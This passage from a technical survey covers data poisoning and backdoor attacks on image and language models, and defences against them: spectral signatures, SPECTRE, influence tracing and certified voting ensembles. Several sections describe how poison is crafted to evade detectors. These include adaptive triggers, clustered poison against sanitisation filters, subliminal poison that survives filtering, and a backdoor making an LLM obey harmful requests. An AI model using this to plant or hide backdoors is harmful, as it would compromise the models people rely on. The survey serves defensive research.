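K-means returns two groups even when the class is clean, so the defender still has to work out whether either group is poison. The most reliable check was to train a new network without one of the groups and see how it classified the examples left out. The new network labels real speed-limit signs "speed limit", but labels most of the stop signs with white squares "stop". Comparing the sizes of the groups takes less computation. Clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while poison usually formed a much smaller group. This check fails when there is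 a lot of poison. One class with 30% poison split 71/29, about the same as the most uneven clean class.

With 10% of each class poisoned, the method correctly sorted 99.97% of MNIST digits as poisoned or clean, compared with 58.6% when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on photographs of road signs, where the trigger was a sticky note on a stop sign, or on film reviews, where the attacker had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, to make the clean examples more varied, barely affected the results.

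Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to get around the defence, though they called for more work on the question. But the poisoned examples in their tests made up at least 10% of the target class, and a smaller group is harder to find.

### The direction of greatest variance

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction that separates the poison. For each label, their method works as follows:

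1. Train a network on the suspect data and record a late layer's activations, hᵢ, for every example i with that label.
2. Subtract the average activation, h̄, from each.
3. Find the direction v along which the centred activations vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, and retrain from scratch on what remains. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender thinks likely.

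Here is an invented class of six examples with two activations each. The average is (4, 4).

| Example | Activations | After centring | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | (3, 1) | (−1, −3) | 8 |
| Clean | (1, 5) | (−3, 1) | 2 |
| Clean | (4, 2) | (0, −2) | 2 |
| Clean | (2, 4) | (−2, 0) | 2 |
| Clean | (5, 3) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Poisoned | (9, 9) | (5, 5) | 50 |

The centred points vary most along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. Their squared projections add up to 64 in that direction and 16 at right angles to it. The poisoned example's projection onto v is (5 + 5)/√2, so its score, the squared projection, is 50. This is the highest score, so the method removes that example first.

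The method comes with a guarantee. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and σ² a limit on the variance of the clean examples, and of the poisoned ones, in any direction. If the averages of the two groups are a distance Δ apart, and

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some threshold on the projection separates them, with less than a share ε of either group on the wrong side. At 10% poison, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart. At 1%, they must be 24.5σ apart, because rarer poison adds less to the overall variance and has to lie further out to determine the direction. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The six points fall short of it (Δ² is 72, and the formula requires 115), yet the method finds the poison easily.

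Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images carrying a trigger, such as one coloured pixel. Before removal, the backdoor worked on 74% to 99.9% of triggered images in the 16 main tests. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the tests and missed 57 of 250 in the worst. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate was within a percentage point of the error rate of a network trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poison, so the defence depends on the network to amplify the trigger.

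The spectral method did less well against less obvious poison. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned images with correct-looking labels and no visible trigger. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images, even though the defender knew which class to search and 100 of that class's 800 images were poisoned.

### Poison in a direction of low variance

The spectral method can also fail when clean examples vary widely in ways unrelated to the poisoning. If the clean points in the six-point example were spread three times as widely at right angles to the diagonal, that would become the direction of greatest variance, with scores totalling 144 against 64 along the diagonal. The clean examples would score between 18 and 72 and the poisoned one would score 0, so the method would remove clean examples first.

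*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that this often happens in practice. In one test with 125 poisoned images, the spectral method raised the backdoor's success rate from 63% to 83% because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones.

Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. In the stretched example, the clean points have a variance of 28.8 at right angles to the diagonal and 0.8 along it. A point's score in each direction is its squared distance from the clean average, divided by the clean variance in that direction. No clean point scores more than 2.5 in either direction, while the poisoned point scores 90 along the diagonal.

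A real defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so she can't calculate their variance directly. If she uses all the data, the poison contributes to the estimate, and whitening shrinks the direction that would have exposed it. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) points out that every direction then has the same variance, so looking for the one with the largest can't reveal the poison. Hayase and colleagues instead use robust estimators, which stay accurate when a small share of the data is corrupt. These need many examples per dimension, so SPECTRE first compresses the activations from 4,096 dimensions to at most about a hundred. It chooses the number of dimensions separately for each dataset, since no fixed number worked against every attack.

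SPECTRE's final score combines an example's total distance from the centre with its projection onto the main directions. This works whether the poison lies along one direction or several. An attacker can spread the poison over several directions by splitting it into groups, each with its own trigger pixel, and then using all the pixels together after training.

When 250 images were poisoned with a single-pixel trigger, the backdoor worked 89% of the time without any defence, 88% after the spectral method and 0.1% after SPECTRE. Across all 15 tests with pixel or wave-pattern triggers, the backdoor never worked more than 0.4% of the time after SPECTRE. SPECTRE also identified the class the attacker had targeted in every test where the backdoor worked more than a third of the time. However, these attacks were static. Splitting the trigger is a way to evade the older spectral method, and nobody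 had yet designed poison to evade SPECTRE.

### Poison that resembles clean data internally

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an attacker who controls only a small part of the training data, and not the training process, can prevent the separation between the internal representations of poisoned and clean examples that all these detectors rely on.

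Qi and colleagues offer two reasons why poisoned images normally separate from clean ones in a network's internal representations. The network learns a very strong signal for the trigger, because the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image. It also learns the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to the image's content. Qi and colleagues therefore designed their poison so that the network could not fit the training data by relying on the trigger alone. The network had to combine the trigger with the ordinary content of each image, and it represented the poisoned images much more like clean ones. They also varied the trigger so that the poisoned images had less in common with each other.

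They tested two versions of the attack on CIFAR-10, one with a faint pattern blended into the whole image and one with small patches. For comparison, they ran six existing attacks. Each attack used 150 poisoned images labelled with the target class. They tried four detectors, including SCAn, a later method that also analyses clusters of activations. The table gives the share of those 150 images that each detector removed:

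| Detector | Six existing attacks, average | Adaptive attack, blended | Adaptive attack, patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral signatures | 77% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 99% | 7% | 0% |

After filtering with SPECTRE and retraining, none of the existing backdoors worked more than 8% of the time, but the adaptive ones still worked 69% and 95% of the time. Activation clustering did badly even against the existing attacks, and removed nothing in two of the six cases. Poisoned examples made up only about 3% of the target class here, much less than in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

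The adaptive trigger was less effective than the ordinary blended one, working 76.5% of the time without any defence, compared with 89%. The attack also has to use few poisoned images. With 1,000, the network still learned a strong signal for the trigger, and the detectors improved considerably. The activations of poisoned and clean images still differed somewhat. Qi and colleagues could see the difference by drawing the best dividing line between the two groups, but only because they knew which images were poisoned, which a defender doesn't.

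A better detector might exploit the remaining difference, but an attacker could adapt to that detector too. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) explains that any backdoor defence needs some assumption. Latent separability holds for particular attacks, but training on poisoned data does not guarantee it.

### Filters fitted to poisoned data

Data sanitisation is older than these methods and often uses no network. Some sanitisation filters have a weakness because they learn what is normal from a dataset that already contains the poison. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied this weakness by attacking linear classifiers protected by five such filters. The attacker tried to make the classifier worse in general rather than plant a backdoor.

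One filter removes any example that is far from its five nearest neighbours. If the attacker puts six poisoned emails in almost the same place, each has the other five as its nearest neighbours, so all six pass, however far they are from the rest of the data. A second filter trains a model and removes the examples it fits badly. Concentrated poison passes this filter too, because fitting a cluster of identical examples greatly reduces the training loss. A third filter looks for examples outside the main directions of variation in the data, but a large enough cluster can create a main direction of its own.

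Koh and colleagues prove that, for two common kinds of linear classifier, an attacker can use copies of just two poisoned examples, one for each class, to produce any weights she could produce with many different ones. The proof assumes a filter whose accepted region is convex and stays fixed. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to make the copies differ.

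The other two filters measure an example's distance from the average of its class, either in all directions or only along the line between the two class averages. A small amount of poison hardly moves those averages, so clustering the poison does not help the attacker. The attacker instead looks for the most damaging poison that stays within the filter's limit. Carlini and Wagner used much the same approach against detectors of perturbed images.

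In experiments by Koh and colleagues, the attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and the defender removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The error rate of a spam classifier still rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. They counted an attack as successful only if it did significant damage against each of the five defences. Earlier poisoning attacks, which did not take defences into account, all failed this test.

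These attackers knew a lot, including the clean training data and the test set. Their poisoned emails were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any readable message, so a person might notice them. Even so, the results undermine two intuitive defences. The defender can't just discard examples that the model fits badly, because the attacker can choose poison that the poisoned model fits well. A stronger penalty on large weights limits the effect of any single example, but it can increase the damage because it leaves the model less able to fit the poison and the clean data together.

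### Tracing a prediction back to its causes

A defender can also start from a suspicious prediction and look for the training examples that caused it. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out that a small amount of poison can change a prediction only if its influence on that prediction is unusually large. This holds even if the attacker makes the poison look normal.

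The usual way to estimate influence uses gradients. During training, each example pushes the weights in the direction that reduces its own loss. If that push also reduces the loss on the suspicious prediction, the example helped to cause it. One common method, TracIn, multiplies the two gradients together and adds up the results over several saved stages of training:

influence of example i = Σₜ ηₜ · (gᵢₜ · gₜ)

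Here gᵢₜ is the gradient for example i at stage t, gₜ is the gradient for the prediction, and ηₜ is the size of the training step.

Hammoudeh and Lowd found that scoring training examples by the dot product of their gradients with the prediction's gradient works badly for finding poison. Networks learn poison quickly and soon fit it with great confidence, which makes its loss and gradient tiny. Suppose the prediction's gradient has length 1. A poisoned example whose gradient points in the same direction but has length 0.01 scores 0.01. A clean example whose gradient has length 1 and a cosine of only 0.1 with the prediction's gradient scores 0.1, ten times as much. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore divide each gradient by its length, which leaves only the cosine, so the poisoned example scores 1 and the clean one 0.1.

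They tested the change on a deliberately easy case, training networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 photographs and 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". The networks then classified every new zero as an aeroplane, which they had not done without the added zeros. All of the corrected methods consistently listed the zeros among the five most influential examples, but none of the usual methods did.

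To find the target of an attack, Hammoudeh and Lowd calculate the influence of every training example on each prediction the defender is worried about. For an ordinary prediction, these influences roughly follow a bell curve. With 10,000 training examples, the tenth largest would lie about three standard deviations above the middle. If 50 poisoned examples all lay eight standard deviations above the middle, the tenth largest would lie at least that far above it too. Hammoudeh and Lowd rank predictions by a similar score, calculated from the median and a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort. They then remove the most influential examples, retrain, and repeat until the suspicious prediction changes. Unlike the spectral method, this doesn't require the defender to guess how much poison there is.

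In tests on four published attacks, the corrected method identified the poison almost perfectly in speech recordings and text, given a known target, and found most of it in the two attacks on images. The text attack used only 50 poisoned examples among more than 67,000. Hammoudeh and Lowd also report that the method remained effective against an adaptive attacker who had partial knowledge of the system and optimised the poison to evade it. That is a better test than Chen and colleagues or Hayase and colleagues ran. But the defence's own designers built the attack, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, most of whose designers had also tried adaptive attacks.

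There is some reason to expect influence tracing to hold up better than clustering. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the hardest kinds of poison to see. The attack made a network misclassify one chosen photograph by slightly altering 0.1% of the images in ImageNet, all with correct labels. It aligns the gradients of the poisoned images with the gradient that would produce the wrong answer. Influence tracing measures this alignment, so an attacker who removed it would weaken the attack. However, this attack was not one of the four in the tests.

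To trace poisoned examples, the defender needs the training data and copies of the model saved at different stages of training, and must calculate a gradient for every example at each stage. The inputs she checks must include one that the attacker targeted. An attacker could also add examples meant to make the defence remove large amounts of clean data, so Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest that a person take over once removals exceed a set limit.

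### Filtering training data for language models

These methods are now used on text and code. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still describes filtering by unusual representations as a common defence against poisoning. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral method to models that process code. Every attack it tried on them succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

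Poisoned examples become harder to find as language models and their datasets grow. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stays nearly constant as models grow, so the poisoned share of a larger dataset can be much smaller. The spectral method's guarantee requires the poison to lie farther from the clean data as that share shrinks. If the share falls from 1% to 0.01%, the required distance is ten times as large.

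In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examine each fine-tuning example without comparing it with the others. They calculate the gradient that the example would produce on its own and measure its spectral entropy, which is how evenly the gradient is spread over different directions. The entropy is 0.17 if four directions hold 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the gradient, and 1.39 if each holds a quarter. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples tend to have higher entropy than clean ones.

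They tested the filter on four question-answering datasets with four types of attack, and report that it works when 1% to 90% of the examples are poisoned. Clustering is less reliable at both ends of that range, because very rare poison may not form a group and very common poison forms the larger group. For a model with 7 billion weights, the filter takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, or about half an hour to an hour and a half for 100,000 examples. But high entropy, like latent separability, is a pattern that existing attacks happen to produce. An adaptive attacker would look for poison whose gradients are as concentrated as those of clean text.

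In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt filters that examine only the text. Their attack builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by another model, though the text has no apparent connection to the trait. The poison survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, including one in which another model paraphrased every example, which should destroy any trigger that depends on exact wording. They report that a defender can't filter out the poison even if she knows exactly how the attacker inserted it. The attack worked whichever model wrote the data and whichever model trained on it, and it could also plant behaviour that appears only after a password.

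GradSentry examines a model's gradients as well as the text, so it could in principle detect poison that the 11 defences missed. But it looks for the effect of examples that conspicuously change a model's output, and subliminal poison may not do that. Draganov and colleagues recommend that defenders supplement data filters with methods that use a model's internals, and audit the model after training.

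## Voting across separate portions of the training data

A defender who can't find the poisoned examples can still limit how much each one affects the result. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k separate portions, trains one model on each, and takes the most common answer. Liang and Samavi also used voting, with fifty networks, but they were defending against altered inputs and had no guarantee that most of the networks would stay right under attack. Separate portions provide such a guarantee when the attacker can alter only the training data, even against adaptive attackers.

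### How the vote limits the damage

The defender needs a fixed rule for assigning examples to portions. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values, divide the total by k and use the remainder to choose the portion. The rule must depend only on the example itself. If the defender assigned examples to portions in turn, one inserted image would move every later image to a different portion and could change all k models. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged portion always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each portion and fix the random seed.

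One inserted or deleted example then changes one portion, and so at most one model. Levine and Feizi assume the worst, which is that the attacker now controls that model's vote completely. Suppose class A leads with n_A votes and class B is second with n_B. The most damaging change moves a vote from A to B, which narrows the lead by two. After r changes, the lead is still at least

n_A − n_B − 2r

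The answer stays the same as long as this number is positive. If it is zero, the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. The largest number of changes certain to be safe is therefore (n_A − n_B)/2 if ties go to A, or (n_A − n_B − 1)/2 if they go to B, rounded down in both cases.

For example, suppose 100 models vote on a photograph, with 70 for "stop", 20 for "speed limit" and 10 for other signs. If an attacker inserts or deletes 24 training examples, the worst possible count is 46 to 44, and "stop" still wins. A 25th change could tie the vote at 45 to 45, so "stop" is then certain to win only if ties go to it. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different portion. "Stop" therefore still wins if the attacker alters 12 examples.

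### What the certificate covers

The defender can calculate the certificate without clean data. If the training set contains at most 24 inserted examples, the ensemble gives the same answer for this photograph as it would have given without them. That answer may still be wrong for reasons other than the poison.

The certificate applies to one exact input. If someone sticks a white square on the stop sign, the models vote again and the defender calculates a new certificate from the new count. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the method covers backdoors in this way, provided that the trigger alone would not fool models trained on clean data. An adversarial perturbation does fool such models. If it turns most of the votes to "speed limit", the ensemble will certify "speed limit", and the certificate will be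 correct because removing the poison would not change the answer.

### Less data for each model

The number of portions limits the certificate. Even if all k models agree, it can't exceed k/2. But more portions mean less data for each model. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 kinds of German road sign. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still both correct and certified:

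| Dataset | Portions | Examples per model | Average model's accuracy | Vote's accuracy | Changes withstood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
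| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Handwritten digits are so simple that networks each trained on 20 of them, and wrong half the time, are still accurate when they vote. Photographs are much harder to classify, and when CIFAR-10 is split into 1,000 portions, the vote is wrong on more than half of the images even without an attack.

Using more portions can help against larger attacks, which the median doesn't show. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified. Against 10 changes, it was 46.4% with 50 portions and 44.3% with 250. Against 20 changes, it was 19.4% with 50 portions and 34.0% with 250. These attacks are still small compared with that of Qi and colleagues, whose adaptive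 poison evaded four detectors. They used 150 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, which is too many for any certificate based on 250 portions to cover.

Wang and Feizi tried the method on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.9% for a vote of three networks and 18.3% for a vote of sixteen. They used narrower networks for smaller portions, and all sixteen together took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for the single network, but almost six times as long to classify the test images.

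If a model needs at least n examples to be accurate, a dataset of N examples can be split into at most about N/n portions, and the certificate can't exceed half that number. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that no other defence can do much better. If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided its models need as few examples as any method does.

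Voting works much better if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images, and each needs its own portion only for the labels. With 1,000 portions on CIFAR-10, sharing features raised the vote's accuracy from 44.5% to 89.0%, and for half of the test images, changing 392 labels could not make the vote wrong. In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi sorted handwritten 1s and 7s into two clusters without using labels, then gave each model a single label to name the clusters. The vote was right on 95.5% of the test images, and changing 5,952 of the 13,007 labels could not overturn any of the correct answers.

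### Bagging, overlapping portions and run-offs

Bagging is an older method that trains each model on a random sample of the data, so one example can appear in several samples. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) derived a certificate for it. They trained 1,000 models on MNIST, each on 100 digits drawn from 60,000. If 100 of the 60,000 are poisoned, a sample contains none of them with probability (1 − 100/60,000)¹⁰⁰, or about 85%. If the attacker only alters existing examples, an answer is safe when its share of the votes leads the runner-up's by more than twice the remaining 15%. The defender estimates this lead from a limited number of samples, so the certificate can be wrong. Jia and colleagues set the chance of that at 0.1% for the whole test set.

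Bagging had a certified accuracy of 91.1% when an attacker could insert, delete or alter 100 digits. Deep Partition Aggregation with 1,200 portions reached 92.1% for 100 insertions or deletions, but only 86.5% for 100 altered digits, which count as 200 changes under that method. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that separate portions did better than random samples against 10 poisoned examples, with over 46% compared with less than 40%.

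Wang and colleagues' refinement, finite aggregation, lets the portions overlap. With 50 portions and 32 copies of each example, it trains 1,600 models, and each example still reaches 2% of them. A poisoned example can now change 32 votes, but some of those models already vote for the runner-up, so the attacker gains nothing from them. Others vote for a third class, and switching one of these narrows the lead by one vote instead of two. The defender knows how every model votes, so it can exclude these impossible gains when calculating the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy against 10 changes from 46.4% to 50.3%, but took 32 times as much training.

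*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses information that an ordinary vote ignores by adding a second round between the two leading classes, in which every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Suppose the first-round votes are 40 for "stop", 30 for "speed limit", 20 for "yield" and 10 for "no entry", with ties going to "stop". In an ordinary vote, the lead of ten certifies "stop" against five changed votes. If 25 of the 30 models that backed neither finalist prefer "stop", it wins the run-off by 65 to 35, which would certify it against 15. But an attacker can also keep "stop" out of the run-off by putting both "speed limit" and "yield" ahead of it, which takes 11 changed votes. The certificate is therefore ten, assuming that "stop" would beat the other signs in a run-off just as easily.

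The run-off raised certified accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points on MNIST and about 3 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB when applied to separate portions. It required no extra training but slightly reduced accuracy against very small attacks. With 250 portions on CIFAR-10, training took about 3 hours, compared with 47 for finite aggregation with 16 copies. Rezaei and colleagues also report that a version that averages 32 networks on each portion before the run-off gained 27.7 points over finite aggregation. About 20 of those points came from increasing the number of networks from 16 to 32. The same increase added less than half a point on GTSRB, so the larger gain may not carry over to other datasets.

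All these figures are for an attacker who can choose new poison for each test image. A real attacker has to poison the data once, with a single set of examples that works for every input she cares about. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) calculate how many answers one such set can change. For one poisoned example and 50 portions on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that a calculation of this kind raised the guaranteed accuracy from 67.9% to 68.8%.

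### 250 poisoned documents

Researchers used to describe attacks on language models by the share of training data that the attacker controls, which suggested that larger datasets would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They normally used about 20 training tokens per weight, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

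Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor makes the model write gibberish after the trigger. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

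Training on 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet had a similar effect on both. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text for the two smaller model sizes made little difference.

Other backdoors followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that ended with a trigger. In that experiment, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the number of clean examples, which they varied from 1,000 to 100,000.

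These are simple behaviours, and more complex ones may require more poison. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that normally follows. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The largest model they tested was small by commercial standards.

Deep Partition Aggregation needs a lead of 500 votes to certify an answer against 250 inserted documents, or 501 if ties go to the runner-up, so even a unanimous ensemble must have at least that many models. If 80% of the models vote for the leading answer and 10% for the runner-up, the ensemble needs 715 models. Splitting the largest model's 260 billion tokens into 715 portions leaves about 364 million in each. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 18 million weights, about 1/700 of the original size. If the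 attacker edits existing documents instead of adding new ones, the required lead doubles, unless the rule assigns documents to portions by something the attacker can't change.

### The worst case and the likely case

The required lead is so large because the certificate assumes that every poisoned document lands in a different portion and that one document is enough to capture a model. If 250 documents fall at random into 500 portions, about 303 portions receive none, 152 receive one and 45 receive two or more. One or two documents would probably not plant the backdoor, since 100 failed to in the experiments. If each model needed more than 100, an attacker would have to insert over 25,000 documents to capture half of the 500 models. However, the smallest training set that Souly and colleagues used had 6 billion tokens, more than ten times what each of these portions would hold, and smaller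 models might need fewer documents.

Wang and Feizi measured how far the real protection exceeds the certificate. They added a black square to some ImageNet photographs and labelled them as the target class. A vote across sixteen portions can certify at most eight changes. With 32 poisoned photographs, the backdoor worked 70% of the time on a single network and 23% of the time on the vote of sixteen. With 384, it worked almost every time on both. A trigger of one black pixel was harder to learn, and the vote withstood many more poisoned photographs. With 1,281 of them, the backdoor worked 67% of the time on the single network and 0.35% of the time on the vote. Splitting the data leaves the poisoned share of each portion about the same but reduces the number of poisoned examples per network, and a network needs a certain number to learn the trigger.

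These attacks did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who knows the assignment rule could put all her poison into just over half of the portions, so that each model trained on them receives nearly twice as much as if she had spread it evenly. If the rule assigns images by the sum of their pixel values, she might do this by brightening a few pixels to change the sum. Wang and Feizi multiply each pixel by a random weight before adding, which makes the rule harder to manipulate.

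A defender can also calculate how much poisoning each model withstands, instead of assuming that a single poisoned example gives an attacker control of it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) does this for changed labels. It uses full knowledge of each model to compute a separate certificate for every model and class, then combines these into one certificate for the vote. The time needed to combine them grows with the square of the number of portions.

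### Voting on generated text

A language model's answer consists of many tokens, and changing one changes the context for every token after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on one token at a time, and every model then continues from the winning token. The certificate for the whole text is the weakest of the certificates for its tokens.

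Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish two guarantees. Stability means that an attacker can't change the text at all, and validity means that she can't produce a particular harmful text. Suppose 50 of 100 models choose "You" as the first word of a reply, 45 choose "To" and 5 choose a harmful word. An attacker who moves three votes from "You" to "To" changes the first word, but probably does no harm. To make the harmful word win, she has to move 29 votes to it, 17 from "You" and 12 from "To", because it must overtake both.

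In their largest test, they divided 50,000 examples of requests and the software tools that should handle them into 500 portions of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of a language model with 1 billion weights on each. The median certificate was 249 changes, one short of the maximum, and voting gave the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. They give no figure for one model fine-tuned on all 50,000, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is unknown. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, up from 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

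Longer replies are harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker divided a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies into 20 portions and fine-tuned three models of 1 to 4 billion weights. Under ordinary voting, they could certify only about the first six tokens of a reply as unchanged by one poisoned example, and only the first one or two as unchanged by five. Run-off elections raised these figures to about eight and four. They could certify validity for longer, up to about 20 tokens with five poisoned examples. They also tested an attack that was not designed to defeat the vote but poisoned 10% of the preferences, far more than the certificate covers. In its most successful case, the attack worked 49% of the time on a single model and 6% of the time on the ensemble.

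The certificate covers only the data that the defender divides. All 500 tool-choosing models start as copies of one pretrained model, so a backdoor planted before fine-tuning, as in the main experiments by Souly and colleagues, would be in every voter. For the same reason, Jia and colleagues had to assume that nobody had poisoned the pretrained image classifier they used to improve their results on CIFAR-10.

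## Poisoning and perturbation optimised together

An attacker who supplies the pretrained model on which every ensemble member is built can poison that model first and perturb its inputs later. In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020) asked what the attacker gains by planning the two manipulations together. Most backdoor attacks plan them in sequence, fixing the trigger before training the model on it.

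The attacker knows the model's weights and can retrain the model before the defender receives it. This is plausible when developers download models from strangers, but it gives the attacker far more control than someone who can only add a few examples to a training set.

### Three aims in one objective

Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify one particular photograph of a stop sign as "speed limit" with high confidence. She also wants to change the photograph as little as possible, and to keep the model's predictions on other inputs the same so that it still passes its accuracy tests. She can't fully achieve all three aims, because a clean model classifies the unaltered photograph correctly. She has to change the photograph or the model, and either change works against one of her other two aims.

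The joint objective adds up the three aims:

minimise ℓ(t, x + δ, w) + λ · ‖δ‖ + ν · S(w)

Here t is the label "speed limit", and the loss ℓ is small when the model is confident in that label. ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, and S(w) is the share of other inputs whose labels change when the attacker alters the weights w. The constants λ and ν set how much these two quantities count. If she can change only the photograph, this is an ordinary adversarial perturbation, and if she can change only the weights, it is targeted poisoning. If she has to use the same δ on every photograph, it is a backdoor with δ as its trigger.

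The best perturbation and the best weights depend on each other, so Pang and colleagues adjust them in turn. They hold the weights fixed and improve the perturbation with projected gradient descent. Then they hold the perturbed photograph fixed and retrain the model on ordinary training data mixed with copies of that photograph labelled "speed limit". They repeat both steps, starting from the new weights. The process typically settled in fewer than 20 rounds.

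### What each manipulation saves the other

Pang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a 20-class subset of ImageNet, the GTSRB road signs, and photographs of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses. They attacked 1,000 test images from each dataset, with a random wrong label as the target for each. They measured the perturbation's size as a fraction of what the attacker would need without poisoning, and the side effect, meaning the damage to other inputs, as a fraction of what she would cause by poisoning alone.

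They found that accepting a little perturbation greatly reduces the side effects, and vice versa. On road signs, accepting 5% of the full perturbation cut the side effects by more than 48%. On CIFAR-10, accepting 10% of the full side effects cut the perturbation by 37%.

However, poisoning alone lowered accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points on road signs and 0.12 on CIFAR-10, and few defenders would notice if those losses were halved. The attacker had more to gain from reducing this side effect on the ImageNet subset, where poisoning alone lowered accuracy by 3.83 points.

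The combination also reached confidence levels that neither manipulation reached alone. In Pang and colleagues' tests on skin lesions, with each cost limited to 0.2, the model's average confidence in the wrong diagnosis was about 0.25 from perturbation, 0.4 from poisoning and above 0.8 from both.

Whether the two manipulations reinforce each other depends on how their effects are combined. Suppose the clean model gave the wrong diagnosis a confidence of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Perturbation alone raises the odds to 1 to 3, a factor of 6.3, and poisoning alone raises them to 2 to 3, a factor of 12.7. If the factors simply multiply, the odds become 4.2 to 1, a confidence of 81%. This is only a rough guide, because the reported figures are averages over many images. Two manipulations could therefore produce a similar result without helping each other. A better test would compare the joint attack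 with one that had the same two budgets but planned the manipulations separately. The reported comparison was only with each manipulation alone.

### Why a small perturbation saves so much poisoning

Pang and colleagues explain the trade-off with geometry. If the boundary between "stop" and "speed limit" is flat and the photograph lies at a distance h from it, an attacker who only perturbs has to move the photograph the whole distance. An attacker who only poisons instead makes the boundary bulge until it reaches the photograph. Any other image inside the bulge also changes its label, so the side effects grow with the bulge's volume.

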